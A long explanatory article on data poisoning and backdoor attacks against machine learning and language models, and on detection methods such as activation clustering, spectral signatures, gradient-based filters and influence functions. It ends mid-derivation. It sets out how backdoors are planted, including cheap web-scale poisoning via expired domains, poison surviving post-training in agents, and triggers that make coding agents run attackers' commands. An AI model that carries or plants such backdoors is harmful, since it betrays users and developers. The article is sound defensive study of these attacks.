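# Finding and removing poisoned training data with data attribution

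## What poisoned training data is and what it does to a model

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone inserts or alters training examples so that the finished machine learning model misbehaves. For example, a poisoned spam filter might block legitimate mail, or a poisoned coding assistant might run a harmful command when a certain phrase appears. The attacker doesn't need access to the model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first known attack of this kind to 2006, against software that wrote detection rules for computer worms. The problem has grown, largely because developers now train models on far more data than anyone could read.

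Defenders try to find poisoned examples and undo their effect. Some methods look for statistically unusual examples. Others use training data attribution, which estimates how a model's behaviour would change if certain training examples were removed or weighted differently.

### How a model learns from its examples

A model learns from a collection of examples called the training set. For an image classifier, each example is a picture with a label such as "cat" or "stop sign". For a language model, each example is a stretch of text, and the model learns to predict each next word. The model is in effect a very long formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters.

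The loss measures how wrong the model is on one example. It is close to zero when the model gives the right label a high probability, and large when the model is confident and mistaken. If z₁ to zₙ are the training examples and θ stands for all the parameters together, training looks for a θ that makes the average loss small:

(1/n) · [L(z₁, θ) + L(z₂, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)]

The gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. The training program averages the gradients of a small batch of examples, moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with the next batch. A poisoned example changes the model through this average, because the program treats its gradient like any other.

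Activations are the intermediate numbers that a neural network computes between its input and output. The activations for each training example define a point in space, and examples that the network treats as similar tend to be close together. Many detectors look for unusual clusters of these points.

Developers first pretrain a language model on huge amounts of text, mostly from the public web. They then turn it into an assistant through several rounds of fine-tuning, which is further training on smaller, more specific sets of examples. Together, these rounds are called post-training. An attacker can poison the data used in either stage.

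### What the attacker wants

Early attacks tried to ruin a model altogether. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes one against SpamBayes, an email filter that learned from its users' mail. The attacker sent spam filled with words common in ordinary email. The filter learned to associate those words with spam and gave legitimate mail high spam scores. NIST notes that ordinary performance metrics usually reveal this kind of damage.

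Targeted poisoning is harder to notice because it changes the model's answer on only one or a few inputs. Goldblum and colleagues mention an attack on speech recognition that changes how the system transcribes a particular person saying a particular digit. This would barely affect accuracy on a test set of thousands of recordings.

A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. In the first well-known case, BadNets (2017), researchers added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels to a class of their choice. The trained classifier then put any picture with the patch into that class. In text, a trigger can be a specific word, a sentence or even a style of writing (Li, Zhao and colleagues, *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, 2026). Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models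 at scale* (2026) compares a backdoor to a conditional instruction that the model has learned, to do what the attacker chose if a certain phrase appears. Such a model behaves normally under almost all conditions, so someone who does not know the trigger could test it for a long time without finding the backdoor.

Attackers also differ in whether they control the labels. Those who do can flip them, for example by labeling a picture of a stop sign "speed limit", but anyone who looked at the picture would notice. A clean-label poison is an example whose label or answer still looks correct to a human. NIST gives malware detection as a realistic case in which attackers don't control the labels, because they can submit files to a shared security platform but antivirus programs assign the labels.

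Poisoned pictures can do harm even when they are correctly labelled. In one family of attacks that Goldblum and colleagues describe, the attacker slightly changes ordinary pictures of, for example, dogs until their activations are close to those of one specific picture of a bird. The changed pictures still look like dogs, but training on them teaches the model to associate nearby activations with "dog", so it misclassifies the bird. A clean-label backdoor, which also uses correctly labelled examples, typically takes more poisoned examples than one with false labels, according to NIST. But a human reviewer is of little use against it, so a detector has to work from activations, gradients or the example's effect on the trained model.

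### Poison and honest mistakes

Every large training set contains errors that nobody planted, such as pictures that annotators mislabeled and web photographs with the wrong caption. Other examples are correct but rare, like a single photograph of an unusual dog breed among thousands of Labradors. A detector that searches for unusual examples can flag all of these as poisoned.

Random label errors and deliberate poison affect a model quite differently. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that neural networks tolerate large amounts of random label noise, but a minuscule amount of adversarial noise can be enough to introduce a specific mistake. A plausible reason is that random errors pull the parameters in many directions and largely cancel out, while five hundred poisoned images with the same patch and the same false label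 all pull in the same direction.

Patterns that work like a backdoor can also arise without an attacker. If most of the horse pictures in a dataset have one photographer's logo in the corner, a classifier may learn that the logo means "horse", though nobody intended it. NIST reports a theoretical result that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. Every detector therefore relies on some assumption, stated or not, about what poison looks like. Harmful data doesn't require an attacker either, since fine-tuning on narrow bad data such as insecure code can produce the broad harmful behaviour known as emergent misalignment.

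### Who can tamper with the data

Anyone who owns a web page is a possible attacker of models that learn from the web. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer who uses one has to download the pictures afresh. Some of the domains expire in the meantime, and whoever buys a lapsed domain decides which picture the old address delivers, while the caption stays the same. Carlini and colleagues calculated that for $60 they could have poisoned 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular datasets of captioned images. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 pictures. For $1,000, a buyer could have controlled some of the images in each of the ten datasets they studied, with shares ranging from at least 0.02% to at least 0.79%.

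Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way, because developers train on official snapshots of it, and the timing of those snapshots was predictable. Editors revert vandalism within minutes on average, but a false edit that is live when a snapshot is taken stays in that snapshot.

Some of these attacks have simple defenses. Carlini and colleagues alerted the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six adopted integrity checks, which compare a cryptographic fingerprint of each downloaded file with that of the original. However, the checks also reject pictures that their hosts have resized for harmless reasons. The team recommended protecting against malicious Wikipedia edits by collecting articles in random order, or by holding content back long enough for moderators to correct it. In 2023 they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset.

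A person can also get text into the training data just by leaving comments on web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, and detected comment sections on 3.4% of them. The study also found that automated advertising was not a workable way to insert poison, and that only some types of poison survive when developers have the scraped text rewritten as synthetic data.

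Other contributors, such as users who rate products, report spam or talk to a chatbot that learns from its conversations, send their data straight to the collector. Goldblum and colleagues cite Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that users manipulated in 2016. People who upload datasets for others to reuse can also poison them, including datasets used for post-training. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report from November on the post-training supply chain of coding agents, warns that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters) can trigger remote code execution, where an outsider's commands run on the user's machine. Fewer people handle post-training data than web text, but a company that downloads someone else's dataset or partly trained model also gets any poison it contains.

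At least one group is openly trying to poison training data. Poison Fountain, which started in January 2026, asks website owners to place hidden links to corrupted data on their pages so that AI companies' crawlers collect the data. The group says on its website, "We want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). The material resembles technical documentation and source code in several languages but contains errors of meaning or logic, and the server generates a new version for every request.

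It is not publicly known whether any of this material has affected a commercial model. At the launch, Landymore could not yet tell how many sites would take part or whether AI companies could easily filter the material out. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) searched Common Crawl's index for captured pages, but notes that the operators of commercial crawlers do not publish what they fetch or store. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether those crawlers collected the material, let alone whether it affected a model.

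A planted web page can also mislead a chatbot without poisoning its training data. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a writer who posted a made-up ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating it less than 24 hours later. Despite the post's title, that speed suggests the chatbots found the page through live web search rather than training. Dropping the page from the search results would fix this, but deleting a poisoned training example doesn't undo its effect on a model that has already learned from it.

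### How few examples are enough

Access to the data would matter less if an attacker had to control a fixed share of it. Even 0.1% of a modern pretraining set is an enormous amount of text, and that amount grows with every generation of models. Much earlier work measured attacks in percentages, which implied that larger models were safer.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and were trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to teach the model a fairly harmless backdoor: producing gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured success by the rise in perplexity, a score that goes up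 as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 already meant visibly degraded text.

With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of a standard training run for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so their share fell more than twentyfold while the effect stayed about the same. One explanation the team considers is that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution.

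Other experiments gave similar results. Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing model to add a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, and varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to add a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success. Outside contractors often supply fine-tuning data, and an attacker could infiltrate one, but researchers have paid less attention to how feasible this is.

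The result has limits. The planted behaviours were simple, the largest model was small compared with commercial systems, and continued training on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would last through realistic post-training.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned the pretraining data of models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, then used clean post-training to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks on a computer. The backdoors survived, and they worked more often in the larger models. The poisoned models scored within a point of the clean ones on general benchmarks, so capability tests did not reveal the backdoors. The main runs used far more poison than Souly's, up to 0.1% of the text, so the two findings can't simply be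 combined. Still, the largest model sometimes showed the planted behaviour even with the smallest amount of poison, which was close to Souly's in amount of text.

### Before training and after a failure

A defender who screens data before training has no model failure to trace back to its cause. The defender has the training examples, perhaps a small trusted set, and sometimes a trial model trained on all the data. They have to score every example without knowing what the attacker wanted, or whether there is an attacker. These methods assume that poisoned examples usually differ from ordinary ones. Region of Non-Interest, an early method in NIST's survey, adds each example to the training data and rejects it if the model's accuracy drops. This is far too slow on a large dataset, and it would tend to miss backdoors, which leave accuracy unchanged. NIST adds that screening generally works better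 when the attacker controls a relatively large part of the data. An attacker who knows the filter can also try to build examples that pass it.

The other position is that of an investigator, who works from something the model has already done wrong, such as misclassifying a particular image or running a command that nobody asked for. The investigator looks in the training data for the causes of that output, which is called the attribution target. This is a much narrower question than whether anything in a hundred million documents looks odd. But the investigator can't begin until the model has failed and somebody has noticed, which for a backdoor may require stumbling on the trigger.

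### Measuring a detector

Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of poisoned examples that a detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged examples that really are poison. The two can lie very far apart, because precision also depends on how rare poison is. If r is recall, f the false alarm rate (the share of clean examples that the detector flags by mistake) and p the poisoned share of the dataset, then

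precision = r·p / [r·p + f·(1 − p)]

If 500 of 50,000 training images are poisoned, a detector with 99% recall and a 5% false alarm rate will catch 495 of them. It will also flag 2,475 of the 49,500 clean images, so only 17% of the 2,970 flagged images will be poisoned.

If Souly's 250 poisoned documents were among 100 million, a detector with perfect recall and a false alarm rate of 0.1% would flag all 250, along with about 100,000 clean documents. Its precision would be 0.25%, or about one poisoned document in every 400 flagged, and would be even lower if it missed any of the 250. To reach 50% precision with perfect recall, it could raise only 250 false alarms in the whole collection, a rate of 0.00025%.

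Many papers instead report AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad example scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUC is useful for comparing methods because it does not depend on the defender's alarm threshold. But it can mislead because it also does not depend on how rare the poison is. If each of the 250 poisoned documents scores higher than 99.9% of the clean ones, AUC is at least 0.999, but this could be the same detector with 0.25% precision.

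The harm from low precision depends on what the developer does with the flagged documents. Reading 100,000 documents to find 250 poisoned ones is a lot of work. Deleting them all unread removes only 0.1% of the data, which the developer might gladly accept unless the false positives are mostly rare and valuable text, such as documents in a small language.

The final test of a defence is whether the model, after training on the cleaned data, has a low attack success rate and still performs well on ordinary inputs. The attack success rate is the share of attack inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Rates from different papers are not always comparable. Hu and colleagues, for instance, count a success if any of 32 attempts on the same prompt produces the planted behaviour, which gives a higher rate than a single attempt would.

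An attack's success rate need not fall in proportion to the share of poisoned documents a filter removes (its recall). In Souly's pretraining runs, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work and 100 were not. A filter with a recall of only 60% would have cut the 250 to 100, which might have stopped the attack. If an attacker planted 1,000 documents, the same filter would leave 400, more than the 250 that worked.

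## Finding poisoned examples as outliers

The simplest way to look for poison is to search for examples that are unusually far from the rest. How well this works depends on what the defender compares. Suppose a picture of a stop sign with a small sticker is labeled "speed limit". Its pixels are much like those of thousands of other road sign pictures. But a network that has learned the backdoor relies on the sticker to classify the picture, so its activations for that picture can differ sharply from those for real speed limit signs. From 2018 onwards, researchers moved from comparing inputs to comparing activations and then gradients.

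### Distance from trusted data

Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, assumed that a developer could check a small part of the data by hand. Their filter sorts this trusted data by label and gives each example an outlier score, such as the distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour. The cutoff might be the score that 99% of the trusted examples stay below. The filter scores each new example against the trusted ones with the same label and drops it if its score is above the cutoff. If the trusted data is representative, this should remove about 1% of the clean examples.

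The team tested the filter on simple linear classifiers, against an attacker who knew everything about the classifier and calculated which examples would do the most damage. On a spam dataset, adding 20% poison raised the error rate from 11.2% to 19.5%, and the filter lowered it to between 11% and 14%, depending on the outlier score used. On handwritten digits, where the task was to tell a 1 from a 7, the same share of poison raised the error rate from 3.7% to 39.1%, and the best versions of the filter lowered it to about 7%.

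These poisoned examples were easy to find because the attacker had not tried to hide them. An example far from the others affects a linear classifier more, so the attack placed each one as far out as the rules allowed. Flipping the labels of randomly chosen emails did less damage but was harder to detect, since the emails were real. With 20% of such poison in the spam data, the filter reduced the error from 18.0% to 14.9%, undoing a little under half of the damage.

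### Clusters of activations

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method that needs no trusted data. The defender trains a network on all the data, including the poison, and records the activations of its last hidden layer for each training example. Within each class, the defender compresses these activations to about ten numbers per example and uses k-means, a clustering algorithm, to split the examples into two groups. In a poisoned class, one group should hold the real members and the other the poison.

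However, k-means returns two groups even when the class is clean. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of deciding whether one of them is poison:

- Compare their sizes. Clean classes tended to split roughly in half, while a class with 15% poison usually split 85 to 15.
- Calculate the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the groups are.
- Train a new network without the suspicious group, then use it to classify that group. If it labels most of the supposed speed limit signs as stop signs, they are probably poison.

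Retraining was the slowest of these but worked best. The faster tests could fail. The groups split 71 to 29 in a class of warning signs with 30% poison, but they also split 70 to 30 in one clean class of digits. The silhouette score for the warning signs was the same with and without poison.

With 10% poison in each class of handwritten digits, clustering the activations separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. It also found every poisoned film review in a test where the trigger was a made-up signature. But poison made up about a tenth of the class or more in all these experiments, and the triggers were conspicuous. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that activations may not separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single changed pixel in CIFAR-10,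 a standard dataset with 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes.

### Spectral signatures

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) searched for a direction in the activations rather than a cluster. If many images in a class share a trigger, the trigger should shift their activations the same way. This spreads the class's activations along one direction, even if those of the poisoned and clean images still overlap.

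To find that direction, the defender trains a network on all the data, takes the activations for one class and subtracts their average. A standard matrix calculation, singular value decomposition, then gives the direction v along which the activations vary most. Each image's score is its squared position along v:

score = [(activation − class average) · v]²

The defender removes the highest-scoring images in a class, taking out 1.5 times the largest number of poisons they expect. They don't know which class the attacker chose, so they do the same in every other class and then retrain the network from scratch.

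For example, suppose a class has 100 images, of which 10 are poisoned. The clean activations have a variance of 1 in every direction, and so do the poisoned ones, but the trigger has shifted the poisoned ones by 3 along one direction. The class average therefore moves by 0.3. The poisoned images are centred 2.7 beyond the new average, and the clean images 0.3 behind it. For a poisoned share ε and a shift d, the variance along this direction is

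1 + ε(1 − ε)d² = 1 + 0.1 · 0.9 · 9 = 1.81

Since the variance is only 1 in every other direction, v should point along the shift. The average score is then 2.7² + 1, or about 8.3, for the poisoned images and 0.3² + 1, or about 1.1, for the clean ones.

The individual scores still overlap. If the noise follows a normal distribution, removing the 15 highest-scoring images would remove about eight of the ten poisoned images and about seven clean ones. Tran and colleagues proved that the scores separate reliably if d² is at least 6/ε times the variance. In this example, d² would have to be at least 60 times the variance, but it is only 9 times.

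With one poisoned image in 100, the variance along the shift would be 1.09. A variance estimated from 100 images is typically off by about 0.14, so if the activations have dozens of dimensions, some other direction will seem to vary more by chance. The calculation would return that direction instead, and the scores along it would be unrelated to the trigger.

On CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to a class of 5,000. The triggers were small shapes, some of them single pixels, so this kind of test can work even when the trigger is tiny. In the main experiments, the poisoned networks assigned between 74% and 99.9% of triggered test images to the attacker's class. After one round of removal and retraining, that rate was within a percentage point of a clean network's. Even in the worst case, where the method missed 57 of 250 poisoned images, the attack's success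 rate fell from 74.2% to 2%.

Precision was low, however. If the defender expects up to 250 poisoned images and runs the algorithm on all ten classes, it deletes 3,750 images, of which at most 7% can be poison.

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) showed how much the method depends on poisoned images having clearly different activations from clean ones. The attack's poisoned images have correct labels and no visible trigger, and their activations barely differ from those of clean images in the same class. The researchers ran the spectral test on only the class that contained the poisoned images and let it flag 135 images, of which up to 100 could have been poisoned. The test found no poisoned images for most pairs of classes, and almost half of them in its best case.

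Natural variation can also interfere with the test. If a class contains both indoor and outdoor photographs, and this difference produces a variance of 4 along some direction, the 1.81 from the worked example is no longer the largest variance, and v points from indoors to outdoors. SPECTRE, which Hayase, Kong and colleagues introduced in 2021, is designed to correct for this. It estimates the average and spread of the clean data with robust statistics, which limit how far outliers can distort the result. It then rescales the activations so that the clean data varies equally in all directions, which makes the trigger's extra variance stand out again.

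This helps only if the estimate is good and the poison shifts the activations. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE on an attack against methods that compress a large training set into a small synthetic one. SPECTRE separated the poison well on a dataset of house numbers but not on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy on STL10 never exceeded 50%.

*SCRUB-FL* (2026) still uses spectral scores to pick out suspicious examples in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies them to models of computer code, and reports attacks that succeeded every time with only 1% of the data poisoned. Poisoning so little of the data adds little variance for a spectral test to detect.

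### Neighbours with a different label

Some clean-label attacks target a single picture, like the one that alters dog pictures to make a model mistake a particular bird for a dog. The altered pictures would look normal to a person, but most of their nearest neighbours in the network's activations are pictures of birds.

Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, built a detector on this mismatch. It drops a training image if the image's label is not the most common one among the k images with the most similar activations. The poisoned dogs are also close to each other, and they all count toward "dog", so k should be more than twice the number of poisons. A generous guess at that number is enough.

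In 16 attacks on CIFAR-10 with 50 poisoned images each, the detector caught 799 of the 800, and none of the attacks worked afterwards. Removing the images farthest from the centre of their class caught only 395. The detector also dropped 0.6% of the clean images, which is about 300 in a training set of 50,000, or six for every poisoned image. It also had the advantage of a network trained only on clean data, which a real defender might not have.

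The vote fails if there are too many poisoned images. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) found in *Bullseye Polytope* that poisons usually passed the test when they outnumbered the real examples of the target's class in the fine-tuning data, because their neighbours were then mostly other poisons with the same label. Raising k enough to stop the attack completely meant discarding more than 70 images from a small fine-tuning set, 45 of them clean.

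### Isolated gradients

A poisoned example is harder to disguise in its gradient, which shows how the example changes the network, than in its activations, which show how the network represents it. Even if an attacker alters a picture only slightly, its gradient must still push the model towards the wrong answer on the target for the attack to work.

Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) found in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* that, early in training, the gradients of effective poisons move away from those of their own class. These gradients also differ greatly from each other, so each poison is isolated. Their method, EPIC, uses k-medoids clustering to group examples around representative ones, and drops isolated examples as training continues. Dropping the examples with the highest loss instead removed more clean data and still missed effective poisons.

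Spectral signatures therefore rely on the assumption that poisoned examples resemble each other, while EPIC relies on the assumption that they are isolated. Sever, a filter with a formal guarantee, also examines gradients, but it uses a spectral test and so makes the same assumption as spectral signatures. A defender who doesn't know the attack has no obvious way to choose between these assumptions.

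### GradSentry and language models

Most of these detectors examine one class at a time, but a language model that writes free text has no classes. Two earlier methods for text cluster the fine-tuning examples instead. CUBE (2022) clusters them by their activations. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) introduced GraCeFul, which uses gradients. It computes a gradient for each example, converts it into frequencies much as audio software does with sound, compresses the result and then clusters the examples. Clustering requires enough examples to form groups, and it can fail when poisoned examples are very rare or make up most of the data.

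Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, score each example separately. Their method uses the model's output layer, a large matrix that turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. For one training example, the gradient of the loss with respect to this layer is a matrix of the same size:

G = (p₁ − y₁)h₁ᵀ + (p₂ − y₂)h₂ᵀ + … + (p_T − y_T)h_Tᵀ

There is one term for each token position t. The vector pₜ holds the model's probability for each possible next token, yₜ has a 1 for the correct token and zeros elsewhere, and hₜ is the model's internal state. To save time, GradSentry keeps only the first eighth of the rows and columns.

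It then calculates the 16 largest singular values of this smaller matrix, σ₁ to σ₁₆. Each one measures the strength of the gradient along one of its main directions. Dividing each value by their total gives shares q₁ to q₁₆ that add up to 1, and the normalised entropy is

H = −(q₁ log q₁ + q₂ log q₂ + … + q₁₆ log q₁₆) / log 16

H is 0 if the whole gradient lies along one direction, 0.5 if it spreads evenly over four, and 1 if it spreads evenly over all 16. Zhao and colleagues argue that a clean example mostly reinforces things the model can already do, which takes few directions. A poisoned example also has to teach the link between the trigger and the planted response, so its gradient spreads out more and H is higher.

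To set the threshold, GradSentry draws a smoothed histogram of H for the whole dataset. If the histogram has two clear peaks, the threshold is the lowest point between them, and examples above it count as poison. If not, for instance because the data is clean, the method uses a fixed threshold of 0.7.

The main tests used Llama-2-7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, with four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger. The triggers were rare tokens, a fixed sentence, words spread over several parts of the prompt, and a rewrite in the style of the Bible. In each of the 16 combinations, 10% of the examples were poisoned. Without a defence, the attack success rate was between 50% and 99.5%. GradSentry flagged every poisoned example, and the attack success rate with it was 0% in all 16 combinations.

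| | GradSentry | GraCeFul | CUBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall on WebQA | 100% | 89–90% | 100% |
| F1 on WebQA | 70–73% | 94–95% | 49–53% |
| Recall on the other three datasets | 100% | 98–100% | 98–100% |
| F1 on the other three datasets | 97–100% | 99–100% | 31–71% |
| Share of data kept when none is poisoned (average) | 97% | 79% | 73% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. On WebQA, a dataset of web search questions, GradSentry's F1 of around 70% means that only 54% to 58% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. It removed 250 to 300 clean examples along with the 340 poisoned ones. GraCeFul removed almost no clean examples there but missed about one poisoned example in ten.

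Despite those misses, all three methods stopped these attacks when 10% of the data was poisoned. The attack success rate after GraCeFul was 0% in 15 of the 16 combinations and 0.3% in the other, and after CUBE it was always 0%. GradSentry had an advantage at other poison shares. Its recall stayed at 100% across shares from 1% to 90%, whereas the average F1 of the other two fell to 50% or less when most of the data was poisoned.

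A developer who doesn't know whether there has been an attack will care more about the last row of the table. GradSentry discarded about 3% of clean data on average, and 11% on WebQA. If one example in a thousand were poisoned and the false alarm rate were 3%, only about 3% of the flagged examples would be poison, even with perfect recall. Still, losing 3% of a fine-tuning set may be acceptable. The method is also fast. At the reported 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, a million examples would take 6 to 14 hours.

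Detection depends heavily on which layer the gradients come from. With gradients from a middle layer, F1 could fall to 18%, the score a detector would get by flagging every example when 10% are poisoned. Zhao and colleagues chose the output layer because a backdoor has to change the model's output.

The main weakness of the evidence is that all the attacks planted the same response, a fixed piece of text inviting the user to click on a malicious link. That text had nothing to do with the questions, so GradSentry may have detected the strange ending rather than anything common to backdoors. A backdoor that produced a plausible wrong answer or subtly insecure code might look quite different.

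Zhao and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about the method. This attacker added ordinary sentences to the prompt and put part of the correct answer before the link. GradSentry still caught every example, which the team attributes to the malicious link dominating the gradient. They did not test an attacker who searches directly for poisoned text with low entropy, or one who plants a different response.

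### Too many false alarms

Many other defences need a set of clean examples to start from. In *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) examined whether an outlier test could provide one. None of the five selection criteria they tried on CIFAR-10 picked out clean images precisely enough, and several did worse than random selection against at least one attack. Precision matters because the five defences they tested that rely on such a set broke down when less than 1% of it was poisoned.

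A model trained only on clean data has a high loss on poisoned examples. Meta-Sift uses this difference and can select about 5% of a dataset as clean with high confidence. That is enough to start most of the other defences, but it leaves open what to do with the other 95%.

*SAGE* (Han, Atefi et al., 2026) measured how much clean data several of these methods discard. It used three clean-label attacks, each of which poisons 500 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 to make a model misclassify one chosen picture. With a network trained from scratch, EPIC removed around 20,000 images, only about 60 of them poisoned. Deleting the same number at random would have caught about 200. Even so, the attacks then worked in only 5% to 10% of trials, which fits Yang and colleagues' argument that only some poisons are effective. But accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 95% to 88%.

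Deep k-nearest neighbours, by contrast, removed no more than about 400 images on average, but it caught only between 19 and 219 of the 500 poisoned ones. Peri and colleagues had reported that it caught 99% in smaller attacks.

### A few hand-checked examples

Han and colleagues' method, SAGE, assumes that an expert has checked a few training images and found both poisoned and clean ones. With only clean examples, a detector can learn what normal data looks like, but it has to treat anything unusual as suspicious. Known poisons help it narrow the search.

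In the standard setting there are just 22 checked images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes, and two poisoned ones. This is too few to train a classifier, so SAGE takes a weighted vote instead. A separate network, trained on a different dataset, turns every picture into a list of 256 numbers. SAGE then compares each unchecked picture x with each checked picture j using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The estimated probability that x is poisoned is

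g(x) = [sum over the poisoned checked images of exp(τ · sim(x, j))] / [sum over all checked images of exp(τ · sim(x, j))]

SAGE removes the picture if g(x) is at least 0.5. The number τ, which the network learns during training, controls how strongly the most similar images dominate the vote.

Suppose τ is 13, and a picture has a similarity of 0.6 to all 20 clean images and 0.9 to both poisoned ones. Each poisoned image then has about 49 times the weight of a clean one, and g is 0.83. If the similarity to the poisoned images were 0.7, g would be 0.27 and the picture would stay. The two poisoned images have more total weight than the 20 clean ones when their similarity to the picture is higher by more than about 0.18.

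Against the three attacks on a single picture, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average. It removed between 769 and 995 images, of which 35% to 51% were false alarms. The attacks worked in 15% to 100% of trials without a defence and in at most 5% with SAGE. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 0.3 to 5.1 percentage points. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, SAGE found only about half of the poisoned images, but the success rate of the one attack tested there fell from 30% to 10%.

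Its results on backdoors were weaker. Han and colleagues tested four clean-label backdoors, each with 500 poisoned images in one class of CIFAR-10. In Narcissus, the attacker optimises the trigger without seeing the developer's data. In the three Wicked attacks, the attacker uses a fixed trigger but chooses carefully which images to put it on. The table gives the attack success rate after each defence and, in the last row, the accuracy on ordinary pictures. FLARE is a newer detector that uses the activations of all hidden layers.

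| | No defence | SAGE | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 13% | 4% | 12% | 5% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 27% | 89% | 90% | 7% |
| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 46% | 94% | 56% | 10% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 34% | 94% | 76% | 7% |
| Clean accuracy | 95% | 93–95% | 90–95% | 90–94% | 46–55% |

Activation clustering nearly eliminated one backdoor and had almost no effect on the other three, though all four poisoned the same share of the data. FLARE suppressed all four backdoors but discarded so much clean data that the classifier was wrong about half the time. SAGE was the only method that substantially reduced all four while keeping the classifier useful, but it still left an attack that worked on 46% of triggered pictures.

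How the defender chose the checked clean examples mattered more than how many there were. SAGE removed at least six times as many clean images when the checked examples were picked at random instead of in equal numbers from each class. Random selection can leave a rare class with no checked example to vote for it, so its members are easily mistaken for poison.

The hardest part in practice may be finding the two poisoned images. Professional annotators in the study by Zeng and colleagues missed more than 86% of poisoned pictures with altered features and correct labels. Careful forensic work after an incident might do better, but by then the defender already knows about the attack. SAGE is therefore better suited to finding more poisoned examples once someone has found a few than to screening unfamiliar data.

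That works only if the images marked as clean really are clean and the remaining poison resembles the poison that the expert found. Han and colleagues did not measure what happens if a poisoned image is marked as clean. An attacker could also make the poisoned images more varied, though this might weaken the effect of each one, and the team has not yet tested SAGE against such an attack.

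## How attribution methods score a training example

Training data attribution estimates how a model would behave if a given example had never been in its training data. An outlier test only measures how unusual an example is, so it can flag examples that had no effect on the model and miss poisoned ones that look ordinary.

The direct way to find out is leave-one-out retraining. The defender trains the model on all n examples, removes one, trains again from scratch in the same way, and compares the two models on the attribution target. If t is the target, θ the original parameters and θ₋z the parameters after training without example z, then

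leave-one-out effect of z on t = L(t, θ₋z) − L(t, θ)

A positive result means the loss on t rises without z, so z was helping the model give the answer in t. Suppose t is a picture of a stop sign with a sticker, paired with the model's wrong answer, "speed limit". Poisoned examples should have positive effects, because removing them makes the wrong answer less likely. If the investigator pairs the same picture with the right answer, "stop sign", the poisoned examples should have negative effects.

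Scoring every example this way takes n + 1 trainings, or 50,001 for a dataset the size of CIFAR-10. Training usually starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order, so two models trained on identical data can differ by more than the effect of one example. In their survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) note that the number of trainings grows with the square of the precision required, so halving the error takes four times as many.

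### Deriving the influence function

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted a method from statistics that estimates the leave-one-out effect from a single trained model. The method calculates the effect of giving one example slightly more weight, and extrapolates from that to the effect of removing it.

Let R be the average training loss, and let ∇ stand for the gradient. Giving z a small extra weight ε means minimising R + ε·L(z), which shifts the best parameters from θ to θ + Δ. All slopes are zero at a minimum, so

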